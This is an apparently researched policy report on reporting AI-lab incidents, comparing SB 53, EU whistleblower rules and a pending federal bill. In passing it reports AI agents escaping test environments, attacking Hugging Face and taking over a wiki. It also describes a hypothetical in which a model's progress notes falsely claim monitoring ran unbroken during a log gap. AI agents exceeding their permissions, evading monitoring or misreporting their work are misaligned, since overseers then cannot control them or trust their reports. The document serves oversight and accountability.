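She can report the intrusion to the police or, in the United States, to the FBI's online crime centre, since breaking into a computer is a crime whether a person or an AI does it. Neither specialises in AI labs. Cal OES accepts reports about AI labs, but her case almost certainly falls below the threshold for a critical safety incident. She could also complain to her state's attorney general. The coalition that wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack relied on consumer-protection and privacy laws, which don't require mass casualties. But the attorney general would need to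 know which company to write to.

She can't use the EU's whistleblower tool, because she has no professional connection to the lab, or its complaints tool, because that tool doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents. Being the victim doesn't entitle her to complain that the lab failed to report the break-in, but she could do so if her business also sold a chatbot built on the lab's model, because that would make her a downstream provider.

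No reporting channel is set up to identify which lab an unknown agent came from. Even Hugging Face, a specialist company that found the intrusion itself, disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A small business may never learn where an agent came from unless the lab comes forward.

### How far people have used these channels

California has published no figures on individual reports, and the Commission's page on the whistleblower tool gives no count either. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce yearly summaries of covered employees' reports, leaving out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

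*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an early public complaint about SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an outside watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, so releasing the model without those safeguards would be a violation even if nobody was harmed.

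OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

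The allegation had a clear legal basis, and the Midas Project could support much of it from OpenAI's own publications. But the group could not see the test results or the experts' reasoning, which would show whether OpenAI had good grounds for its view of the model's autonomy. An employee on the team could have supplied both. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Bonta sued OpenAI nine months later, but under other laws.

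Outside groups also have no dedicated place to report that a developer has violated its own framework. The Cal OES portal is for incidents and developers' risk summaries, and SB 53 describes a route to the Attorney General only for employees, though anyone may write to his office.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The best-known warning from inside a lab in 2026 was posted on X rather than sent through any of these channels. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported his complaint that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. According to the news agency AP, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. AP's account doesn't mention a report to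 a regulator.

Coxon said he first took his concerns to his bosses at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* He also considered moving to a safety role there, but decided that this would still make him complicit in the race to build more powerful AI.

No regulator seems to have been able to act on what Coxon said, because he objected to the race itself, and no law in California or the EU forbids labs from racing. SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger only if the danger is specific, and a researcher who worked on the early stages of training might not be a covered employee. The law also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, so a report to the Attorney General would have done little to change public opinion, if that was his aim.

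His decision to go public had quick political effects. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business said they agreed that development needed to slow down, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin. He told the Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, which could end in human extinction. Former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also gave evidence. According to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), Menin encouraged other current and former staff to come forward, "either on the record or confidentially". Individuals could therefore also report to the Council,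 although it doesn't supervise AI labs.

The council had some power to make companies appear. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply with a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it.

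Council members found it harder to get answers. They asked Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, about a press report that the company had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. She replied that she had not been involved and didn't know whether that was the reason (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). A regulator with investigative powers could then have demanded the personnel files.

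### What makes a report usable

An authority can do most with a report that gives it something to check. If the engineer in San Francisco wrote that her lab was reckless and that its models were out of control, an official would have to agree or disagree with her in general terms. She could instead write:

- that the monitoring log for a named cluster has a gap from 11:10 p.m. on Saturday to 4:15 a.m. on Sunday, and that she found it herself on Monday morning;
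- that the model's progress notes for those hours claim that recording ran without interruption;
- that she reported a shorter gap three weeks earlier, with the ticket's number and the name of the manager who closed it;
- that at a meeting on Wednesday she heard managers agree to call the weekend a planned test;
- that she believes SB 53 required a report to Cal OES within 15 days, and why.

This version separates what she saw from what she concluded. An official can use the dates to work out when a report was due and to compare her account with the company's. He needs to know the legal duty to tell whether his office can act, and the Cal OES form asks for this reasoning directly. She doesn't have to be certain the company broke the law, but she should say what she doesn't know, such as whether the security team later filed a report without telling her.

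It also helps to say where the evidence is. If a subpoena asked for a specific log and ticket by name, a company would find it harder to respond with public documents, as Bonta alleges OpenAI did. An insider can identify a record without copying it, which may be safer because copying confidential files can create legal problems. AIWI advises people to consult a lawyer before contacting the AI Office and offers to connect them with lawyers who work for free.

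The same details can identify the person who wrote the report. If only one engineer saw both gaps and attended the meeting, her managers will know who she is as soon as an investigator asks about those details, even if she never gave her name. She could leave out the meeting and report only the gap in the log, which several people could have noticed, but the authority would then not have the strongest evidence that her managers had concealed the incident. She can delay that choice by using the AI Office's inbox, where she can report the gap first and discuss with officials how they would use the rest before she sends it.

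## Legal protection for people who report

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason, or for none, unless a specific law forbids it. Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, but most cover only reports of illegal acts. This leaves a gap at AI labs, where much of what worries staff breaks no law. For example, a lab can legally test a model in a poorly isolated environment or train one it may not be able to control.

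The engineer in San Francisco who believed her company's newest model could help criminals plan cyberattacks would fall into this gap, because her company had broken no law. If it fired her for reporting the danger, her legal position would depend on her duties at work and whom she had told.

### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

The problem became widely known in 2024 through a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. The company asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although his stake was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The news site Vox reported the terms that May, and the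 press coverage forced OpenAI to say it would not take vested equity from former staff. The law had offered Kokotajlo little help.

In June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "Right to Warn". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking out. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law didn't protect them because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. They asked AI companies, which had no obligation to comply, to stop enforcing such terms against people who raised concerns about risk and to accept public disclosure where other routes had failed.

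In a July complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

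The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which makes it unlawful to impede people from communicating with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the federal bill of the same name, explains that the rule applies whether or not an agreement stopped anyone from reporting. An employee who reads a contract that seems to forbid disclosure may stay silent even though no court would enforce the contract. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC, so it would not have helped someone who wanted to warn another agency, or the public, about a dangerous model.

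### California's two laws

SB 53 partly closes the gap by forbidding frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee for reporting a danger, even if no law has been broken. Covered employees are those whose jobs include managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so they are protected even if they turn out to be wrong. But the danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk.

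The whistleblower sections use somewhat wider definitions than the rest of the Act, according to the text in AGORA's archive. They apply to any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that a frontier developer makes, including models below the computing threshold. A safety employee at OpenAI could therefore have reported a danger from the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack without knowing how much computation its training used. The sections also count a theft of weights that damages only property as an incident, whereas the company must report a theft only if it results in death or injury.

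The catastrophic threshold is still a serious limit. Suppose an OpenAI safety employee had warned the Attorney General in late May 2026 that agents were using an internal software store to reach the internet. To be protected, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. The attack that followed did far less harm than that. She would have had a stronger claim to protection if she could show that OpenAI was breaking its published framework, because a covered employee can report any violation of SB 53's duties, even if the danger is small.

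Under the Act, a covered employee can safely report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. This list doesn't include Cal OES, the office that receives incident reports. Other parts of the Act mention Cal OES passing on covered employees' reports, and courts must interpret the Act liberally, so a judge might extend the protection to reports made to Cal OES, but an employee can't count on that.

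California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers part of what SB 53 leaves out. It protects any employee who reports to a government agency, which would include Cal OES. But the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation, and a critical safety incident isn't itself a violation. The company breaks the law only if it fails to report the incident on time or breaches another duty.

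This means an employee may be better protected if she waits to report. If an engineer tells Cal OES about an incident three days after her company discovers it, the company still has 12 days to file its own report and may have done nothing illegal, so section 1102.5 might not protect her. If she waits until the sixteenth day and the company has filed nothing, she has a violation to report. A covered employee can avoid this problem by sending the same report to the Attorney General, at least if she can show a catastrophic risk, but her colleagues outside the safety team don't have that option.

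A covered employee can sue if her employer retaliates. She must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. When deciding, the judge must consider whether refusing the order would make other employees afraid to speak up. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

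SB 53 adds few remedies of its own for retaliation. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a civil action for injunctive relief (a court order requiring or forbidding an action), in addition to remedies under existing law. The Act sets no minimum payment for a dismissed employee, and its penalties of up to $1 million apply to failures such as not reporting an incident, not to retaliation.

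SB 53 treats confidentiality agreements much as the SEC's rule does. A developer may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, and must remind these employees of their rights through workplace notices or a yearly written notice. But a promise not to criticise the company in public could still be valid if it left the employee free to speak to the Attorney General and the other listed recipients. If SB 53 had applied in 2024, it might have given Kokotajlo a safe way to warn the state, but it would not have given him the right to warn the public, which he was risking his equity to keep.

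### What European law adds

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Each member state implements it through its own law. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, managers, trainees, former staff, job applicants, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues who help someone report. An engineer in Paris who tests a lab's models for an outside firm would therefore be protected, whereas SB 53 excludes an engineer doing the same job in San Francisco.

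To be protected under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without clearly violating them. The Directive has no general protection for reports of lawful dangers. This matters less under the AI Act, which imposes a duty to reduce systemic risks, so failing to deal with a serious danger can itself be a breach. In California, the same failure may be lawful if the company's framework allows it.

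The Directive also protects people who go to the press or the public if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action, normally within three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with it properly, for example because officials were colluding with the company. Jacob Coxon's posts about the race between AI labs would probably not have qualified even in Europe, because he objected to the industry's direction rather than to a breach of the AI Act.

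Proving retaliation is easier than in California. Once a person shows that she reported and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had another justification.

These protections may not reach someone who works in the United States. The San Francisco engineer can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but EU countries apply the Directive through their own laws and courts, while California law governs her job. SB 53 doesn't list the AI Office as a recipient, and section 1102.5 covers breaches of American law, not of EU regulations. If her employer found out and dismissed her, she might have no remedy in either the EU or the United States. The confidentiality that the European Commission promises to users of the tool may be her only protection.

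### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues note that the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", applies only to government employees. Federal protections for private-sector staff mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, but New York's general whistleblower law also protects reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety.

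Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors, three of them Democrats. The sponsors were responding to contracts like OpenAI's. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements were discouraging current and former staff from going to the federal government.

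The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The lapse need not have caused harm, so an engineer could report poorly guarded model weights before anyone stole them. An "AI violation" is either an AI-related breach of federal law or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

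The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. The bill requires a reasonable belief, so an honest but groundless suspicion would not qualify. This is a little stricter than Luskin's description in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, which says they would only have to act in good faith.

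Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could take away these rights or force her into private arbitration.

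The table compares the main rules as of 1 December 2026.

| | SB 53 | California's section 1102.5 | EU Whistleblower Directive | Federal bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees | Staff, contractors, shareholders, suppliers' staff and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Dangers that break no law | Yes, if they result from a catastrophic risk | No | Not in general | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
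| Outside recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities | Government and law enforcement agencies | Competent authorities, including the AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Who must prove what | Employee shows that the report contributed; employer then needs clear and convincing evidence | Same | Employer must justify the harm once the person shows a report and a detriment | Same as SB 53 |
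| Public disclosure | No | No | Under certain conditions | No |
| Financial awards | No | No | No | No |

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Rand Paul had objected earlier that month to block a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI models, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Grassley's attempt also failed, and his bill was still pending on 5 November.

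The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in the Senate's health and labour committee since its introduction. In a letter, 22 groups urged the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. That same month, two House members released another draft law with whistleblower protections, the Great American AI Act, which they later split into separate bills. The House Science Committee approved its share of these bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

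If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The change of majority may not hurt the bill's chances, because its sponsors are evenly split between the two parties.

### Would the federal bill have protected a warning about OpenAI?

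Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. No comparable federal law requires this, and the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. A company could point to almost any step it had taken and claim that the employee had no protection.

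OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack shows how such a dispute might go. If an engineer had warned Congress on 8 July that the agents would escape again, OpenAI could have answered that it had already blocked the escape routes it knew about. The attack began three days later, which suggests that blocking those routes was not enough, but the engineer could not have known that when she wrote.

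The objection is sound, though somewhat overstated. The bill protects an employee who reasonably believes she is reporting an AI violation, so she wouldn't have to prove the company's response was inadequate. But she would still have to explain why she thought it was, perhaps without knowing everything the security team had done. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would let her report the danger without judging the company's response.

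They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. As written, it would protect someone who reported that her lab had broken SB 53 only if the facts also revealed a breach of federal law, a security vulnerability or a neglected danger. This is a large omission, because most rules on frontier AI are state laws.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53 excludes contractors and the federal bill includes them, but neither deals well with people who work for independent testing organisations. These evaluators may learn that a lab has hidden a bad result or misled a regulator. But the lab does not employ them, and their organisation may work with the lab through an unpaid partnership.

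The federal bill would prohibit an evaluator's own firm from punishing her for reporting the lab. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for her work, so it would not clearly stop the lab from retaliating by refusing to work with her again or cutting off her firm's access to its models. She would know before reporting that her firm might lose its most important partner as a result. To address this, Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and widening the definition of an employer to match.

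The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, suggests that such definitions matter. Grassley and another lawmaker who wrote it complained that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the law. In many of them, the complainant worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered contractors' employees. Gitau and colleagues hope that Congress can avoid repeating this history with AI. The Department of Labor would also handle complaints under Grassley's bill.

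### Proving retaliation

Even someone whom the law clearly covers has to show that she was punished because of her report. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide that speaking up isn't worth the risk.

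Suppose a lab dismisses an engineer for missed deadlines six weeks after she contacts the Attorney General. Under SB 53, she first has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The timing helps her case, and so would a manager's message about the report. If she reported anonymously, that protected her at first, but it would make her case harder to prove because the company can claim it never knew who made the report.

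Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation whenever an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of her report, an idea borrowed from another California law, SB 497. The company could still rebut the presumption, but the engineer would no longer need the manager's message to start her case. An employer could still wait more than 90 days to retaliate, or give her a smaller equity grant at the next annual review.

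Delay is a particular problem for employees on work visas. Someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled foreign workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The federal bill would make them wait 180 days before going to court. Gitau and colleagues want the law to expressly ban retaliation through a person's immigration status and to let the person stay and work temporarily while a complaint is pending.

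They also say the bill should allow temporary court orders, as SB 53 does. The bill already provides some temporary relief, because it borrows its procedure from an aviation whistleblower law that lets the Department of Labor order provisional reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause. But this helps a visa holder only if the department acts within her 60 days.

### Equity and financial awards

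Much of an AI researcher's pay is in shares or similar instruments, which back pay may not fully cover. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for an Anthropic engineer, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If equity were exactly half, double back pay for a year out of work would be about $557,000 without equity, or $1.1 million with it. Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let someone recover vested equity, but courts disagree about unvested shares. A senior researcher may have several years' worth of unvested shares, so they want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

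That change still might not help someone in Kokotajlo's position. The bill forbids retaliation for giving information to listed recipients or taking part in an investigation, but OpenAI put his equity at risk for refusing to sign an agreement, which the bill doesn't list as a protected act. The bill would stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against someone who makes a protected report, but not from asking people to sign one. Gitau and colleagues recommend a ban modelled on the SEC's rule. Although the sponsors wrote the bill in response to restrictive agreements, without such a ban it would do less about them than SB 53 does for covered employees.

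Another criticism is that neither SB 53 nor the federal bill pays people for reporting. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. Under the False Claims Act, a person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. According to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley (2026), whistleblowers helped the government recover $5.3 billion under that law in the 2025 fiscal year. An employee of an AI lab might use the law if the lab had sold a model to a federal agency on the basis of invented safety tests.

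Awards would be hard to transfer to AI safety because they are a share of the money a company has to pay. The federal bill creates no fines that could fund them. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so an award at the SEC's rates would be at most $300,000, or about six and a half months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Most near misses would produce no penalty, and therefore no award. Awards could even encourage someone to wait until a danger had become a finable violation, when an earlier warning would have been more useful. Protecting employees' equity seems a better first step, since it removes a loss they already fear.

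### Trade secrets and security

Labs have good reasons to restrict what their staff disclose. A description of how a lab guards its weights could help someone steal them, and test records may contain customers' data or reveal training methods that were expensive to develop. An employee may not realise how valuable a detail is to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, and publishing it cannot be undone.

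Companies can also object that "substantial danger" is a matter of opinion. Some people at AI labs believe the whole industry is heading towards disaster. If the law protected every disclosure based on that belief, an employee could pass on almost any confidential document as a warning. Words such as "specific" and "reasonable" are there to prevent this. Coxon's general warning about losing control of AI would probably fail such a test, but an engineer's report about a named cluster with broken monitoring could pass.

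These concerns are strongest for public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect it when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. They would exclude classified information from this protection, but not trade secrets or technical details that could help an attacker. An employee acting alone would have to judge whether the danger was imminent and how much she could safely reveal. The EU accepts the risk of misjudgment under similar conditions. American lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting only the disclosure needed to convey the danger.

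Confidential reports to an authority carry much less risk. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before they share a report. The federal bill has no such safeguards, yet it would protect disclosures to any of the 535 voting members of Congress. Their offices may be poorly equipped to store details of an unfixed security flaw. Rules on how congressional offices handle such material would address much of the employers' objection without reducing anyone's protection.

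Trade-secrets law, like most whistleblower law, does not protect employees who report dangers that break no law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The federal AI bill would protect an employee's job if she reported a lawful danger, but only for "any lawful act" of providing information. A company could argue that revealing its trade secrets to report such a danger was unlawful because the 2016 shield did not apply. Congress could prevent that argument by extending the shield to the dangers that the AI bill covers.

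## How internal channels connect with reports to authorities

Concerns about a lab often reach someone inside the company before they reach an authority. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. The letter cited The New York Times.

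The employees warned about weak monitoring in general, so OpenAI had no incident to report to Cal OES. But a record of such a warning can later help an authority establish what a company knew and when.

### What the law requires of an internal channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees, the staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a reasonable way to raise concerns anonymously. The developer must give the person who raised the concern a monthly update on the investigation and its response, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). To update someone it can't identify, a company needs something like a numbered mailbox that both sides can write to.

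The California law also requires the company to share these concerns, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company doesn't have to share a concern with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. The law doesn't specify who must investigate or how long an investigation may take, and it doesn't require the company to pass the concern on to an authority.

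According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, an employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that the company has broken the Act or that its activities present a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. She is protected from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee whose suspicion is honest but poorly founded may therefore have no protection if her manager works out that she used the channel.

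In Europe, the Whistleblower Directive requires most companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal channel. AI developers that have signed the EU Code of Practice are also expected to promote a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3. The measure's examples include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and making the policy easy to find, for instance on its website. Another example is not retaliating against a worker who gives an authority information about systemic risks, if she has reasonable grounds to believe the information. Because these are only examples, a company could argue that it meets the measure in other ways.

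The table compares the three sets of rules as of early December 2026.

| | SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the channel | Covered employees | Workers; the company may open it to contractors and others | Workers |
| Anonymous reports | The company must allow them | Each country decides | Not specified |
| Response to the person | Monthly updates | Confirmation within seven days, feedback within three months | Not specified |
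| Who deals with the concern | Not specified, but officers and directors see it at least quarterly | An impartial person or department | Not specified, but the company should act on reports appropriately |

### What labs tell their staff

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. It also has an anonymous hotline. Staff can separately flag unexpected model behaviour under a framework the company introduced in September 2026.

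Anthropic included its channel in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. As of 2025, staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying it out. Reports about that officer's own conduct could go to members of the board. Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The channel covered only breaches of Anthropic's own policy, and reports went only to people within the company.

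SB 53 also requires Google and Meta to have an internal channel, but no company has to publish its procedure. This makes it hard for outsiders to compare the channels, and for someone considering a job at a lab to find out who would investigate a complaint.

It is even harder to tell whether staff trust these channels. The Code of Practice mentions anonymous surveys as a way to check whether workers know about the channels and feel comfortable raising concerns, but it doesn't require companies to publish the results. A petition gives some idea of how many people will voice a concern openly, but not of how many trust their employer's hotline. In 2026, Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a call for the US government to slow the pace of AI development. She guessed, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi, that the signers made up 8–10% of all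 staff at frontier labs. Some of them may worry about the speed of the whole industry and still trust their employer's hotline, while people who don't trust anyone with their concerns may not have signed.

### When an internal concern starts a deadline

SB 53 gives a company 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. This matters in a case like OpenAI's in May 2026, when one team had seen the agents' messages but the incident responders did not yet understand them. A written concern sent through the official channel makes it much harder for the company to argue later that nobody responsible knew.

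Suppose the engineer in the hypothetical weekend case is a covered employee and reports the five-hour gap in the monitoring log through her company's channel. If the gap was a critical safety incident and her report counts as discovery, the dates under SB 53 would be roughly these:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer reports the gap internally |
| 15 | The company's report to Cal OES is due |
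| About 30 | The company owes the engineer her first update |
| Up to about 90 | Officers and directors must have received her concern |

The company's deadline for reporting to the authorities passes two weeks before anyone has to respond to the person who raised the concern, and perhaps months before the board learns of the problem. A company that uses its internal channel only as the law requires could miss the deadline without its directors knowing it existed.

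The order does have one advantage for her. The update must describe what the company has done in response, and a report to Cal OES would surely be worth including. If the update doesn't mention one, she can ask whether the company filed it. By then the failure to report would itself be a violation, and it is easier for her to safely report a violation to an authority than a danger that breaks no law.

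Her concern would have less effect under New York's law, where the 72 hours for reporting start only once the company has determined that an incident occurred. But the date on her concern would at least show how long the company took to decide.

Internal warnings can also matter when no reporting deadline applies. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's office accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. The two employees' warnings could support the claim that OpenAI acted knowingly. They would prove that someone had told executives the company might not notice if agents escaped, but not that executives knew agents had escaped.

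The risk of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep concerns out of writing. A manager may prefer that an employee call, and an employee who wants a record then has to insist on one. Anonymous written reports are useful partly because a manager who doesn't know who has a concern can't persuade them to call instead.

### Contesting a decision not to report

Companies decide for themselves whether an event is reportable, and SB 53 gives staff no right to appeal that decision. A covered employee who disagrees can instead use the internal channel to allege that the company has violated the Act, since failing to report a reportable event is a violation. The company would then have to send her allegation and its response to its officers and directors within a quarter.

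The engineer will do best if she disputes something a director can check. Her managers want to call the weekend a planned test, which would bring it under SB 53's exclusion for evaluations designed to provoke deception. If they had planned a test, there should be a plan from before the weekend and a record of someone choosing the model and cluster for it. She can ask to see both. If the only document describing the test is dated after the weekend, even directors with no technical background can see that this suggests it wasn't planned.

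Such a challenge could have been useful when OpenAI decided that its agents' takeover of the German wiki was not a security incident. An employee's objection would have forced the company to explain its decision to its officers and directors, at least if the objector was a covered employee who could connect the takeover to a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. That connection would probably have been hard to show, because agents posting on a wiki are unlikely to cause mass casualties, and most disputes over near misses will have the same problem.

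### How an authority can compare the two accounts

An individual report is most useful to an authority when it reveals what a company left out. On 10 August 2026, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security incidents. OpenAI answered on 31 August. Two days later, Casar called the response insufficient because it omitted the logs he had asked for, and said he was concerned about the "limited scope" of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack (Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026)).

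He apparently didn't yet know about the two employees' warnings. OpenAI's answer also omitted them, as the October letter pointed out. If either employee had written to his office during the summer, he could have asked about the warnings in his first letter, and OpenAI would have had to address them or visibly avoid them.

Comparing the two reports can also correct an employee's mistake. An employee who sees a model delete a log may think the model was hiding something, while the company explains in its report that a faulty script instructed the model to free up disk space. An official who has both accounts can ask for the script, but one who has only the employee's might open an investigation into a harmless bug.

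In California, company reports go to Cal OES, while covered employees have the clearest protection if they report to the Attorney General. SB 53 doesn't require either office to compare its reports with the other's, so the Attorney General could hold an employee's report that contradicts one Cal OES has accepted from the company. The EU's AI Office receives both kinds of report and should find it easier to compare them, though it would need to avoid revealing the employee's identity when it questions the company.

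### Whether to go inside first

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Directive requires people to raise a concern internally before going to an authority, but there are good reasons to do so. If an engineer sees that a model is running without monitoring, her colleagues can stop it within minutes, while the Attorney General's office might take weeks to read her report. The security team can also tell her whether she has misunderstood what she saw, and any trade secrets stay within the company.

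Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* makes a more general case for objecting from within. He argues that many people at these companies want to do the right thing, that the companies fear losing staff who conclude their employer is behaving badly, and that governments will often be too slow to act. The point about losing staff seems right for researchers whom every lab wants to hire. It is less convincing for an on-call engineer or someone on a work visa, whose departure would do the company little harm.

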